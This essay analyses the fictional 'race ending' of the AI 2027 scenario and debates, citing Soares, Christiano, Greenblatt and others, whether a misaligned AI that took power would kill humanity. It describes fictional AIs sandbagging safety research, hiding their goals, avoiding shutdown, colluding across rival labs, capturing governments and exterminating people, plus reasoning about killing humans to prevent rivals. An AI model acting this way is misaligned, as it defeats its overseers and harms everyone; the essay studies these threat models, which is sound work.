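# Would the AI kill everyone? Extinction and survival in the race ending of AI 2027

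## The race ending and the question it leaves

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, forecasts the next few years of artificial intelligence as a story with dated events. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who came from AI safety research and policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts to make them more engaging. The story opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants, and in one of its two endings everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

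The two endings of AI 2027 share a history up to October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether the leading American AI company should keep using a system that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls back, the company replaces the system with a safer one, and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it. The race ending was written first. AI 2027 describes a process of working forward one period at a time, without aiming at any particular outcome, then scrapping the result and starting again. The slowdown ending was added later to depict a more hopeful way for things to go from roughly the same premises.

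In a 2026 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (episode *50*), Lifland discussed how literally to take the story. AI 2027 was meant to get the large points right, such as the timing, whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far governments get involved. Its writers then filled in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely, including the AIs' goals. In the story, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, resources and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome perhaps 10% or 20%. This estimate matters because what an AI does with a defeated humanity depends heavily on its goals.

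### From Agent-4 to Consensus-1

In AI 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI that outperforms human researchers and runs as hundreds of thousands of copies. OpenBrain meant to train it to follow a written list of principles, but the training mostly rewarded success at long, difficult tasks. Agent-4 ended up with a complicated mix of drives, which AI 2027 simplifies to continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It hides the fact that these drives differ from the principles it was meant to follow. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of this. For instance, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to do that research badly.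 The evidence isn't proof, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

Agent-4's main task is then to design its own replacement. It has not worked out which of its many drives it endorses, so it postpones the question and builds Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. That means gathering power and removing threats so Agent-4 can later grow however it decides it wants to. Agent-5 wins over the company and then the government with excellent advice and skilled but ordinary lobbying. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned but has somewhat different goals, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two reach an agreement. In 2029 they propose a peace settlement under which the United States and China both replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, though the public believes its designers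 programmed it to want both countries to flourish. It has no rival because it takes over the chips on both sides.

Consensus-1 therefore gets its goals from the AIs it serves, Agent-5 and the Chinese AI, and Agent-5 in turn serves Agent-4. Predicting how Consensus-1 would treat people requires knowing the drives of both Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, and there is almost no information about the counterpart's. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the counterpart may have somewhat different goals, and explain that they skipped the details because these "didn't seem important". That is reasonable for the plot, but it leaves a real gap in the account of humanity's fate, since a compromise can include a concern that only one of the parties had.

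### The world in early 2030

By this point machines run most of the physical economy. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI does the planning and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month and use most of their capacity to build more. AI 2027 estimates that such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, which takes around twenty years to double. This industrial expansion is too fast to avoid causing pollution. By early 2030 it has filled the original zones, a second set of zones around the world and large parts of the ocean with robot factories, mines and power plants, and it later spreads into space.

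Governments still exist, and leaders and managers still do their jobs, but AI 2027 calls this a charade. Officials have long been used to accepting what the AIs recommend, and the AIs have captured the political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist them. When Consensus-1 wants to build in areas that humans still occupy, it asks for permission and gets it with little trouble.

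Most people don't work and live very well on a lavish universal basic income. Most diseases have cures, and poverty is over. A few niche trades survive, such as collecting old equipment and selling it to the robot economy for scrap. Everyone understands that humans would lose a fight with the AIs, but people trust the AIs more with each week that passes peacefully.

Consensus-1 stays quiet because it puts great weight on succeeding reliably and can improve its chances by consolidating further, not out of goodwill. In AXRP's interview, Lifland gives a more concrete reason. He says the AIs want to be extremely sure that their industry can run without any human help before they do anything irreversible, and that they have little to lose by waiting.

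In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people impede its building too much and kills them all. It uses biological weapons that spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, then kills the few survivors with drones. It stores scans of its victims' brains before moving on to the rest of the solar system.

### Taking power and killing people

By the scenario's own account, humanity lost well before those deaths, even though the 2030 chapter is titled "Takeover". AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Lifland also puts the point of no return late in 2027, some two and a half years before the killing.

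So whether AIs take power is a separate question from what happens to people afterwards. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar distinction, listing separate milestones for the point of no return, the time when AIs are visibly in charge, and the time when every person is physically dead. He expects people to lose their ability to change course gradually rather than at a single moment, which makes the point of no return harder to date than everyone's death.

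An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or plot against them. In the story, Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, is misaligned because it tells its overseers what they want to hear and is honest only about what they can check, but it mostly does its job without causing trouble. Agent-4, by contrast, knows that its goals conflict with OpenBrain's and schemes accordingly, which *AI 2027* calls adversarial misalignment.

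*Takeover* means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies. *Extinction* means that every living human dies. The race ending is an extinction in that sense, though people who regard a stored brain scan as a surviving person would dispute the label. *Preservation* means that some or all existing humans stay alive after a takeover, with or without freedom. The term covers both a few thousand people under guard on a reserve and eight billion people with comfortable incomes and no say in anything.

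AI 2027 depicts roughly the comfortable version of takeover with preservation in 2029, when Consensus-1 already has all the power that matters and nearly everyone is alive and living well. Extinction comes later in the race ending, and the dispute is over whether an AI in that position would have good enough reason to stop preserving people.

The two questions also depend on different evidence. How likely AIs are to take power depends on how training shapes their goals, whether monitoring catches deception, and how hard companies and countries race each other. These factors don't settle what an AI would do after taking power, which depends on what it wants and what it would give up by leaving people alone. Someone can therefore think a takeover is likely and still doubt that the AI would kill everyone. Lifland, who helped write the ending, puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone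 at less than half.

### Hatred, indifference and a little care

The argument in AI 2027 requires Consensus-1 to be *indifferent* to human survival, meaning that it gives survival no weight, for or against. Consensus-1 has no motive like hatred or revenge, which popular stories about murderous machines usually supply, and the argument does not need one.

Let *b* be what the AI gains by killing people, such as their land or the removal of some small risk. Let *k* be what it loses by killing them, including any use it still has for them alive. Measure both as shares of everything the AI could ever use. An indifferent AI kills when *b* is greater than *k*, even if *b* is tiny and only slightly larger, because it gives no weight to people's survival for its own sake.

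Now suppose the AI cares a little about existing humans, and write *v* for the most it would give up to keep them alive. It kills them only when *b* is greater than *k* + *v*. *Slight kindness* means that *v* is tiny but not zero, such as a billionth of the AI's resources. That would be enough to save people if the net gain from killing everyone were a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, but not if it were a millionth. We therefore can't tell whether slight kindness helps without some idea of the size of that gain.

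An AI that hated people would count their deaths as a benefit. It might kill them even when this set back its other goals, hunting down survivors who posed no obstacle. It might also keep people alive to make them suffer, so hatred would not reliably lead to extinction. An indifferent AI would do these things only if they served some other purpose, just as builders will pour a foundation over an ants' nest but won't go looking for nests elsewhere to destroy.

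AI 2027 itself makes the comparison with insects. It says that Agent-4's drives don't include concern for humanity's preferences "~at all", much as most humans don't care about insects' preferences "~at all". The tilde means "approximately", and it matters here because even a billionth is approximately nothing. An AI could also ignore everything people want and still have some use for their existence. The description therefore puts Consensus-1 close to indifference but does not quite establish that *v* is zero.

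### The date

Much of the public argument about the scenario has concerned the year in its title. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their estimates have since moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance that AI able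 to replace those researchers arrives in 2027 at under 50%.

Whether the AI would kill everyone does not depend on who is right about timing. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, listed the timing of an intelligence explosion as their main disagreement and how well future AIs would treat people as another important one. If every date in the race ending were ten years later, Consensus-1 would still be in the same position, with the same factories and the same people. The delay could make that position less likely to arise if researchers used the time to learn how to give AIs the goals they intend, but it would not change what an AI with Consensus-1's goals had reason to do in that position.

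## Killing humans because they are in the way

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When the only places left for its factories to expand are where people live, it kills them because it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment". AI 2027 doesn't specify what people were impeding, or how badly.

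In the story, economic growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold over a few years, which cuts the doubling time from about twenty years to about eight months. At that rate, industry expands by about 30% in three months. Consensus-1 therefore has to find room for nearly a third more factories just after using up the zones and much of the sea. It plausibly runs short of space, but it's less clear why it has to kill anyone to get more, since it has little trouble getting permission to build where people live.

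### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the reasoning needs six premises:

1. Consensus-1 wants its industry to keep growing fast.
2. It has run out of good sites on Earth that people don't occupy, and it can't yet move the growth into space.
3. People slow it down by being where they are.
4. Killing them costs less than moving them, building around them or putting up with the delay.
5. It can kill everyone with almost no risk of failure.
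6. It gives their survival no weight, or too little to change the decision.

AI 2027 argues for some of these. Agent-4's drives include gaining knowledge and resources, which explains why it would want to grow. To show how fast industry could grow, AI 2027 points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year and that some plants and insects double in weeks. In its most extreme case, industry grows like an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The exact rate hardly matters, because anything that keeps doubling soon runs out of room on Earth. But Consensus-1's robots are spreading through the solar system soon after the killing, so the shortage of sites on Earth looks temporary.

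Most of the race ending describes how the AIs capture governments and build the weapons, which supports the claim that Consensus-1 could kill everyone without endangering itself. The account of Agent-4's training explains why concern for people would fade, but whether it would disappear entirely is a separate dispute about kindness.

The scenario assumes without argument that people slow Consensus-1 down and that killing them is the easiest remedy. People might live on land that it wants. Keeping up the pretence might also slow it down, because an AI that wants people's trust has to pay their basic income, keep their air breathable and ask before it builds. But Consensus-1 could drop the pretence without killing anyone, since people could not stop it.

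In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several ways in which industrial expansion would kill people by default, including "killing humans to the extent they mildly get in the way". He thinks everyone would die if the AIs had effectively all the power and neither they nor anyone able to influence them had a reason to keep people alive. On that view, an indifferent AI would kill people even if they were only mildly in the way, so the argument doesn't need them to be "too much" of an obstacle, as they are in the scenario.

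### Soares's argument from indifference

The general argument predates AI 2027. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth, and that it would have more than one sufficient reason to do so. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

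Soares first points out that plants and animals store a good deal of energy. An AI that burned them as fuel could think or build a little faster, so its probes would reach some galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of reach. He argues that an indifferent AI would not leave the Earth alone just because the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy, since it can use them all. It would harvest a forest whenever the forest yields more energy than the harvesting takes.

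The AI would also kill people if it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light, because the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that the AI would have a defensive reason to kill people, since those who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could endanger the first.

Soares also responds to the objection that people are far more powerful than cows and haven't wiped them out. He replies that nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow, and that their numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. The horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. Soares accepts that an AI that liked having humans around in the same way would not kill them, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build one.

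The horse comparison fits a population decline better than a massacre. Horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, which they could do because they controlled the animals' food and reproduction. Most people in AI 2027's version of 2029 depend on the robot economy in a similar way, so the closest parallel would be Consensus-1 cutting off their income and letting the population shrink. The comparison does support Soares's main point, that usefulness protects an animal only until something more useful replaces it.

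Neither of Soares's energy arguments explains the events of 2030 very well. By his figure, which he gave from memory without rechecking, burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI would therefore gain about ten days of solar power, once. One commenter under his post objected that this store of energy took a long time to build up and would soon be gone, and another replied that the AI could burn it and then put solar panels on the cleared ground. Both are right, and Soares's argument only requires the gain to be above zero. But human bodies are a tiny part of the living matter on Earth, and a few days of energy is a weak motive for an AI that has spent years waiting for the safest moment to act.

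The loss of sunlight would come too late to be a reason for killing people in 2030. By 2035 Consensus-1 has launched trillions of tons of material and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. If it made ten trillion tons into film weighing one gram per square metre, far lighter than kitchen foil, the film would cover less than a thousandth of a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit. The Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight unless Consensus-1 deliberately placed satellites in front of it. A finished Dyson sphere might still freeze the Earth decades later.

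### Christiano's list of likelier reasons

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied under the post that Soares had focused on the wrong motives. He argued that killing people would gain an AI only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually have, so even a weak preference for or against humans would outweigh that gain. He thought three other reasons for killing were each more likely than pure indifference.

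Christiano's leading candidate for why AIs would kill people is war between AIs. Expanding a few days sooner would gain AIs as a group hardly any extra resources in the long run, but it could decide which of two equally matched AIs gets them. An AI in such a war might therefore strip the land that people live on, even if it would rather have left them alone. He also worried that an AI too weak to feel safe might threaten to kill people and carry out the threat to make the rest back down, or might find that killing people was the only way to be sure that they wouldn't threaten it. Finally, an AI might have a motive besides gaining resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant datacentre, be too impatient to delay its expansion into space, or just dislike humans.

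Soares answered that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. In AI 2027 the AIs avoid such a fight by merging. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes nearly the same arrangement, with several AIs building one successor to represent their combined goals.

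Consensus-1 therefore has no war to fight. It isn't racing anyone into space either, since AI 2027 gives theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. So the cause of extinction that Christiano considers most likely is absent from the race ending. It would have been present if Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which were arming against each other in 2028, had failed to reach a deal.

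In December 2027, humans were still a threat to Agent-5. They could probably have shut it down, and they had nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Removing that threat was the AIs' best motive for killing people, but an open attack was too risky, so Agent-5 worked through politics instead. By 2030, Consensus-1 can kill everyone, but it has almost nothing to fear from a population whose leaders approve whatever it proposes.

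### Could people still build a rival?

Soares's defensive argument applies even if people aren't dangerous now, as long as they could build something dangerous later. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever superintelligence they build next, and easier than setting up surveillance good enough to catch clever people trying to evade it. MIRI repeated the point in 2025, saying that an AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate every possible rival will probably use it.

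To build a rival in 2030, people would need many chips, the electricity to run them, and researchers who could work without being noticed. Under the peace settlement, both countries replaced the chips that ran their old AIs with new hardware running Consensus-1. AI 2027 acknowledges that either country could hide datacentres running forbidden AIs, but once most of a country's infrastructure runs Consensus-1, the system has to track them down. The AIs designed this arrangement to catch each other cheating, and people working with salvaged equipment should be far easier to find than a country's hidden datacentres.

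People would still remember how they built the early Agents, and a population left to itself for a century could presumably build them again. Consensus-1 would have to keep watching people for as long as they had any industry of their own.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the same thread that watching humans would take very few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person. The guards would not need much energy compared with what human bodies use, and they would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also look after people and run the technology in their settlements, and they would be copies of systems the AI was already using everywhere else.

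A rough calculation supports his figure. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts, while the Sun puts out nearly 400 trillion terawatts. Even if guarding people took a hundred times as much power as their bodies use, it would take less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. The share would be much larger in mid-2030, when Consensus-1 has only the Earth's industry to draw on, but it would shrink quickly as the AI spread into space.

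If guarding people takes few resources and makes the AI almost perfectly safe from them, fear gives it little reason to kill them. Killing them would only free those resources and remove whatever danger remains. An AI with no concern for people might kill them even for that, but a slightly kind one might not.

The danger that guarded humans would still pose probably matters more than the resources needed to guard them. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be as bad, on average, as losing a billionth of everything, which is a thousand times a trillionth. This could matter to Consensus-1, which cares a great deal about succeeding reliably. The danger would justify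 killing, though, only if guarded people had a real chance of overthrowing Consensus-1, which is much harder than causing serious inconvenience.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI could destroy human technology and leave the people alive, since eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. Most of them would die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains for food. But the suggestion shows that the danger to Consensus-1 would come from people's access to computers and factories, most of which it already controls, rather than from the people themselves.

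### Land, pollution and plans for the Earth

The conflict that AI 2027 describes most directly is over land, but killing people would be a strange way to get it when they could be moved. At Manhattan's density of roughly 28,000 people per square kilometre, all eight billion would fit into an area about the size of Italy, or 0.2% of the Earth's land. They would need food and water, but an AI that can cover the icecaps with factories could presumably grow crops indoors. The AI also has governments that would approve the move.

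Relocating everyone would take work, but so does the killing in the story, which involves a dozen biological weapons, drones and brain scans. An AI prepared to do all this could probably have relocated everyone instead.

Pollution is a better explanation. Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industry were a much more plausible threat to people than a Dyson sphere, and MIRI argues that waste and heat from fast-multiplying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The scenario's robot economy pollutes, but people are still healthy and comfortable in early 2030, so the pollution isn't yet deadly.

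If power use doubled every eight months, heat alone would make much of the Earth unlivable in the middle or later 2030s rather than in 2030. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power today, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Ten doublings, which would take less than seven years, would multiply power use a thousandfold, to about a sixth of that sunlight, and warm the planet by more than ten degrees Celsius. Solar panels would add less heat than reactors, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on an icecap would absorb light that the ice would have reflected. Chemical pollution could do its damage sooner than heat.

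That would kill people as a side effect, whereas Consensus-1 kills them on purpose. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) links the two. Replying to Greenblatt, Levin argues that people would desperately resist as industry ruined their habitat, and the AI would exterminate them to end the resistance. On this reading of the race ending, humans are an "impediment" because they would eventually fight back. Consensus-1 would see that its next few doublings will make the Earth unlivable, expect even a docile population to turn on it when that happens, and strike first.

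This is probably the best reading of the passage, but Levin's argument is about people who can still fight. The people in AI 2027 have handed their weapons, their governments and most of their economy to the AI, and money and captured institutions quiet the anger that pollution would once have caused. If Consensus-1 could persuade people to accept factories next door, it could probably get them to move indoors too.

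By 2035 Consensus-1 has rebuilt the Earth's surface to suit Agent-4, with datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders. This resembles Christiano's example of an AI that wants the Earth in particular, but none of Agent-4's known drives is about the Earth. It wants research, knowledge and power, and it could pursue all of them on Mercury or among the asteroids. AI 2027 allows in a footnote that if the Earth is special to Agent-4 and must be preserved, the material can come from Mercury and the asteroids instead, so the project doesn't physically depend on using up the Earth.

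Christiano also suggested that an AI might kill people because it was in a hurry, but Consensus-1 is not. According to another footnote, Agent-5 cared much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years later would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction. Consensus-1 is just as patient until 2030, then kills everyone after building around them for three months. This may be because waiting made sense only while it reduced the risk of failure, and once that risk was gone, even a trivial delay was a reason not to leave people alone. But a trivial delay would be enough reason to kill everyone only if the AI had no reason at all to spare them.

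## What the AI keeps: brain scans, genomes and human-like creatures

In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the people Consensus-1 kills, and the AI stores the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 it also has a memory bank with the genomes of all plants and animals, including humans. AI 2027 calls these the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era", so the rest of the living world is apparently gone too.

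Consensus-1 also populates the rebuilt Earth with bioengineered creatures that somewhat resemble people, perhaps made starting from the genomes in its bank. They are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in something like offices, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. None of them is a surviving human or descends from one, because no humans survived.

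Keeping the records would take a tiny share of Consensus-1's resources. Suppose a usable scan needs ten bytes for each of the roughly hundred trillion connections in a brain, or a petabyte (a million gigabytes) per person. Chemists have stored data in DNA at around 200 petabytes per gram, and at that density the scans of all eight billion people would weigh about 40 tons. Even if a faithful scan needed a million times more data, the store would weigh far less than a thousandth of the material that Consensus-1 launches into space by 2035.

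The scans are weak evidence that Consensus-1 cares about people. A drive to gain knowledge would be enough to explain them, since each brain holds information that exists nowhere else. Consensus-1 might also be keeping its options open, for instance in case another civilisation would pay for the stored minds.

Scanning also means the AI loses less by killing people. Part of what it would otherwise lose is whatever it could have learned from them or used them for later, and a good enough scan preserves much of that. An AI that was merely curious about humans might hesitate to destroy them if it couldn't copy them, but scans let Consensus-1 keep the information and still take the land.

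### Why the creatures approve

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the offices only briefly, saying that the creatures' approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. In a footnote to the same passage, they call Agent-4's goals a "complicated kludgy mess". Approval isn't among the drives they list there, but one is to do "impressive" research, which requires someone to impress.

In AI 2027, training gives OpenBrain's early models several drives, including "self-presentation", a tendency to frame their results in the best possible light. Agent-3 then learns that impressing and flattering people is useful for nearly every task. At first it does this in order to be a helpful assistant. But reasoning from that goal every time uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and Agent-3 ends up pursuing flattery as a goal in itself. Agent-4 starts as a copy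 of Agent-3, so it starts with the same drive.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar process in real systems in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book. An AI that helps people and an AI that gets people to say it is helpful will often earn the same scores in training, so the scores can't determine which one the developers get. They think current models have been more like the second, and they cite chatbots that flatter users even when the users are close to psychosis. They compare such drives to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, which helps it survive the winter even though the squirrel knows nothing about winter.

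If the AI wants expressions of approval, it doesn't matter much who gives them. A creature bred to approve wouldn't get bored, ask awkward questions or dislike what it sees, as real people sometimes do.

The offices are still an odd detail. Other AIs oversaw most of Agent-4's training, and another footnote in AI 2027 lists "impressing various automated evaluation systems" among the things it is inclined to keep doing. That drive would give it a reason to make more automated graders rather than human-like creatures in offices. The human-like audience makes more sense as a leftover from Agent-3, whose training involved pleasing people.

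The drive must also have survived Agent-4's reflection on which of its urges were its real goals, a question it had put off when it built Agent-5. Greenblatt doubts that this kind of drive would last. He thinks that even if AIs came out of training with specific preferences about the people now alive, they would probably endorse something less specific on reflection. If Agent-4 did the same, it might not want the offices. That wouldn't help the people already dead, and it wouldn't have given Consensus-1 a reason to spare them.

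### Caring about something like a human

Agent-4 has some interest in humans, but Consensus-1 satisfies it with these creatures, which are a new species. This undercuts the common hope that an interest in humans, which AIs might naturally acquire from human writing and feedback, would protect people.

Soares had made this argument two years earlier, in his reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he did not count building an optimised facsimile of humanity as leaving humanity alive. He compared such an AI to people who want to preserve nature. Given enough power, they might well end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, and what they preserved would then be quite different from the nature that exists now.

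The supplement develops the same comparison in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even committed conservationists might edit out mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. They argue that an AI's preference for keeping humans would likewise interact with its other preferences, and that the AI would probably want to make some edits. They suspect that people would not like the results.

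The 2025 book makes the point with a story about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, retells the story in *Book Review* (2025). In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat with it and express constant delight. With one minor complication, it turns out to prefer synthetic partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built to be perfectly engaged and delighted. With a further complication, certain meaningless strings of text trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, and it spends eternity having other AIs send it those strings. In the last version, it ends up preferring angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen.

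The offices in AI 2027 are close to the second version of the story, except that the creatures have bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many complications of various sizes, so on their view even the corgi-people are too human-like to be a likely outcome. An AI that optimised hard for approval would probably find something that triggered its sense of approval better than a pleased face, and after that nothing human-like would remain. Consensus-1 would not keep making creatures that look like people and read reports unless only something fairly specific could satisfy Agent-4's drive.

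That specificity creates a problem for the story, because by 2029 living people already satisfied most of such a drive. They trusted Consensus-1 more every week, and their leaders approved whatever it proposed. AI 2027 doesn't explain what the humans lacked. The creatures may be more excited, more reliable, or happy to live indoors, out of the way of the factories.

An AI that wants more approval could also alter people instead of replacing them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an AI that drugs people to make them express happiness, and Greenblatt mentions one that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. Like the cages in the first version of Mink's story, these methods keep human bodies alive in conditions that many people would consider worse than death. A drive for approval can therefore lead to either extinction or this kind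 of survival, depending on which source of approval suits the AI best.

### What the argument can and can't explain

Consensus-1 could have filled its offices with human-like creatures and left eight billion people alive, so it must have had another reason for killing them, such as needing land. The facsimile argument only explains why its interest in something human-like did not stop it. Corgis and wolves are a similar case. Farmers in Wales bred corgis to drive cattle, but people hunted Welsh wolves, probably to extinction by about 1500, because wolves attacked livestock. Wolves survived in places where fewer people wanted the land.

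A commenter on Greenblatt's notes asked why an AI that acted on small motives would act on the one that people want rather than on a strange alternative, such as redesigning the Earth to "create lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant". Greenblatt agreed that an AI might have strange plans for the Earth but replied that keeping humans alive while carrying them out would take few resources. The same reply applies to the offices, since an AI with even a small separate reason to keep the existing people could have both the offices and the people.

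The facsimile argument is much stronger against the idea that people would survive by being useful or interesting. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, attributes one version to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI that preferred simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying. Others have suggested that an AI with a taste for beauty would keep people around to make art. Musk's company xAI planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans are a source of both. All of these hopes fail once the AI can build a better source of what it wants, just as being useful stopped protecting horses once people had better machines. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "happy, healthy, free people" are almost never the most efficient solution to a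 problem.

They are probably right about that, but people sometimes keep what they care about even when something better is available. Someone who just likes having a dog around might swap it for a better-behaved one, but someone who loves a particular dog would refuse, even if the replacement were better in every way they could name. An AI's care would protect the people who exist only if it cared about them as individuals, rather than as examples of a type.

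Greenblatt thinks minds could differ here. An AI that cared purely about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using some of it first. But he points out that people often have other kinds of motives. Even someone who mostly judges actions by their results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Agent-4's drive for approval clearly isn't attached to anyone in particular, but we can't tell from the creatures whether an AI would also have a little kindness towards existing people.

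### Has a scanned person died?

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote about the brain scans: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." They don't give the argument, but it would have to be that people whose scans are stored can still be brought back, and that only those the robots failed to scan are permanently dead.

The argument holds only if the scans are good, and the robots would have difficulty making them good. The special economic zones were making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output doubled every eight months after that, there would be 50 to 60 million robots by mid-2030, or about one for every 150 bodies. Brain cells start to die within minutes of losing their blood supply, although much of the fine structure lasts for hours. Consensus-1 might have designed its poison to preserve brain tissue, but otherwise many of the scans would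 be of damaged brains.

Even with perfect scans, philosophers disagree about whether a copy could be the same person. The standard example is the teletransporter in Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The machine records every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers stepping into the machine. The question is whether the traveller has gone to Mars or has died and been replaced by someone else.

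Some philosophers hold that a person is a living human animal, or at least that a person survives only as long as their brain stays alive. On either view, everyone died in 2030. If Consensus-1 later ran a scan, it would create a new being with a dead person's memories. The race ending would still be an extinction, however many such beings Consensus-1 created. People who think that a person is an immaterial soul would usually agree that the victims had died, whatever they believe happens to the soul afterwards.

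Others hold that a person survives as long as their memories, character and intentions continue in a suitable way, whether in a brain or in something else. On this view, a victim with a faithful scan is in something like suspended animation. If Consensus-1 runs the scan, that person wakes up, and the race ending will have preserved them, though brutally. If it deletes the scan or never runs it, the outcome is as bad for them as ordinary death. This view has trouble if the AI runs the scan twice, because two separate people can't both be the original.

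Parfit thought that what matters is the continuation of a person's mental life, rather than identity, and that a replica can continue it almost as well as the person could have. So he would have cared less about whether the victims of 2030 had strictly died than about whether anyone ever revived them. As far as AI 2027 tells, nobody has done so by 2035. A stored scan doesn't think or feel anything, so even on the views most favorable to the footnote, nobody who was alive before the killings has any life at the end of the story.

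Greenblatt avoids the metaphysics by asking what the person would want. He counts it as death when an AI uploads people (scans their brains and runs the copies) without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Someone who hated what happened to them after the upload would count as dead, even with a copy running. He defines *literal extinction* as every human in the universe being dead in this sense as a result of an AI takeover and within 300 years of it. He excludes people who knowingly choose to stop existing or to change into something else, and any humans or human-like beings that an AI creates later and that don't really come from people now living.

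By these definitions, the race ending as it stands is an extinction, because nobody consented to the killing and no one is running the brain scans. The human-like creatures don't count as human survival because they do not continue anyone's life, even though they may carry human genes. Similarly, many biologists class dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, but few people would say wolves had survived if only corgis were left.

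Under Greenblatt's rule, the outcome would no longer be a literal extinction if Consensus-1 revived a single person before about 2330 and that person was content with it on reflection. It is strange for one revival to matter so much, although a single survivor would matter similarly under any definition that requires everyone to die. The rule also doesn't avoid metaphysics entirely, because whether people would accept an upload on reflection depends partly on whether they think it would be them.

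In the thread under his post, Soares accepted that various "exotic afterlives" are plausible, including restoration by aliens, but saw no need to mention them when warning people that AI would kill them. He pointed out that most people say they believe in some afterlife but still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding a caveat. Shulman had objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them that they will die should be right about it. The two needn't disagree about the race ending, because someone who dies from a bioweapon within hours has been killed in the ordinary sense, though a stored copy is a reason to hope for something afterwards.

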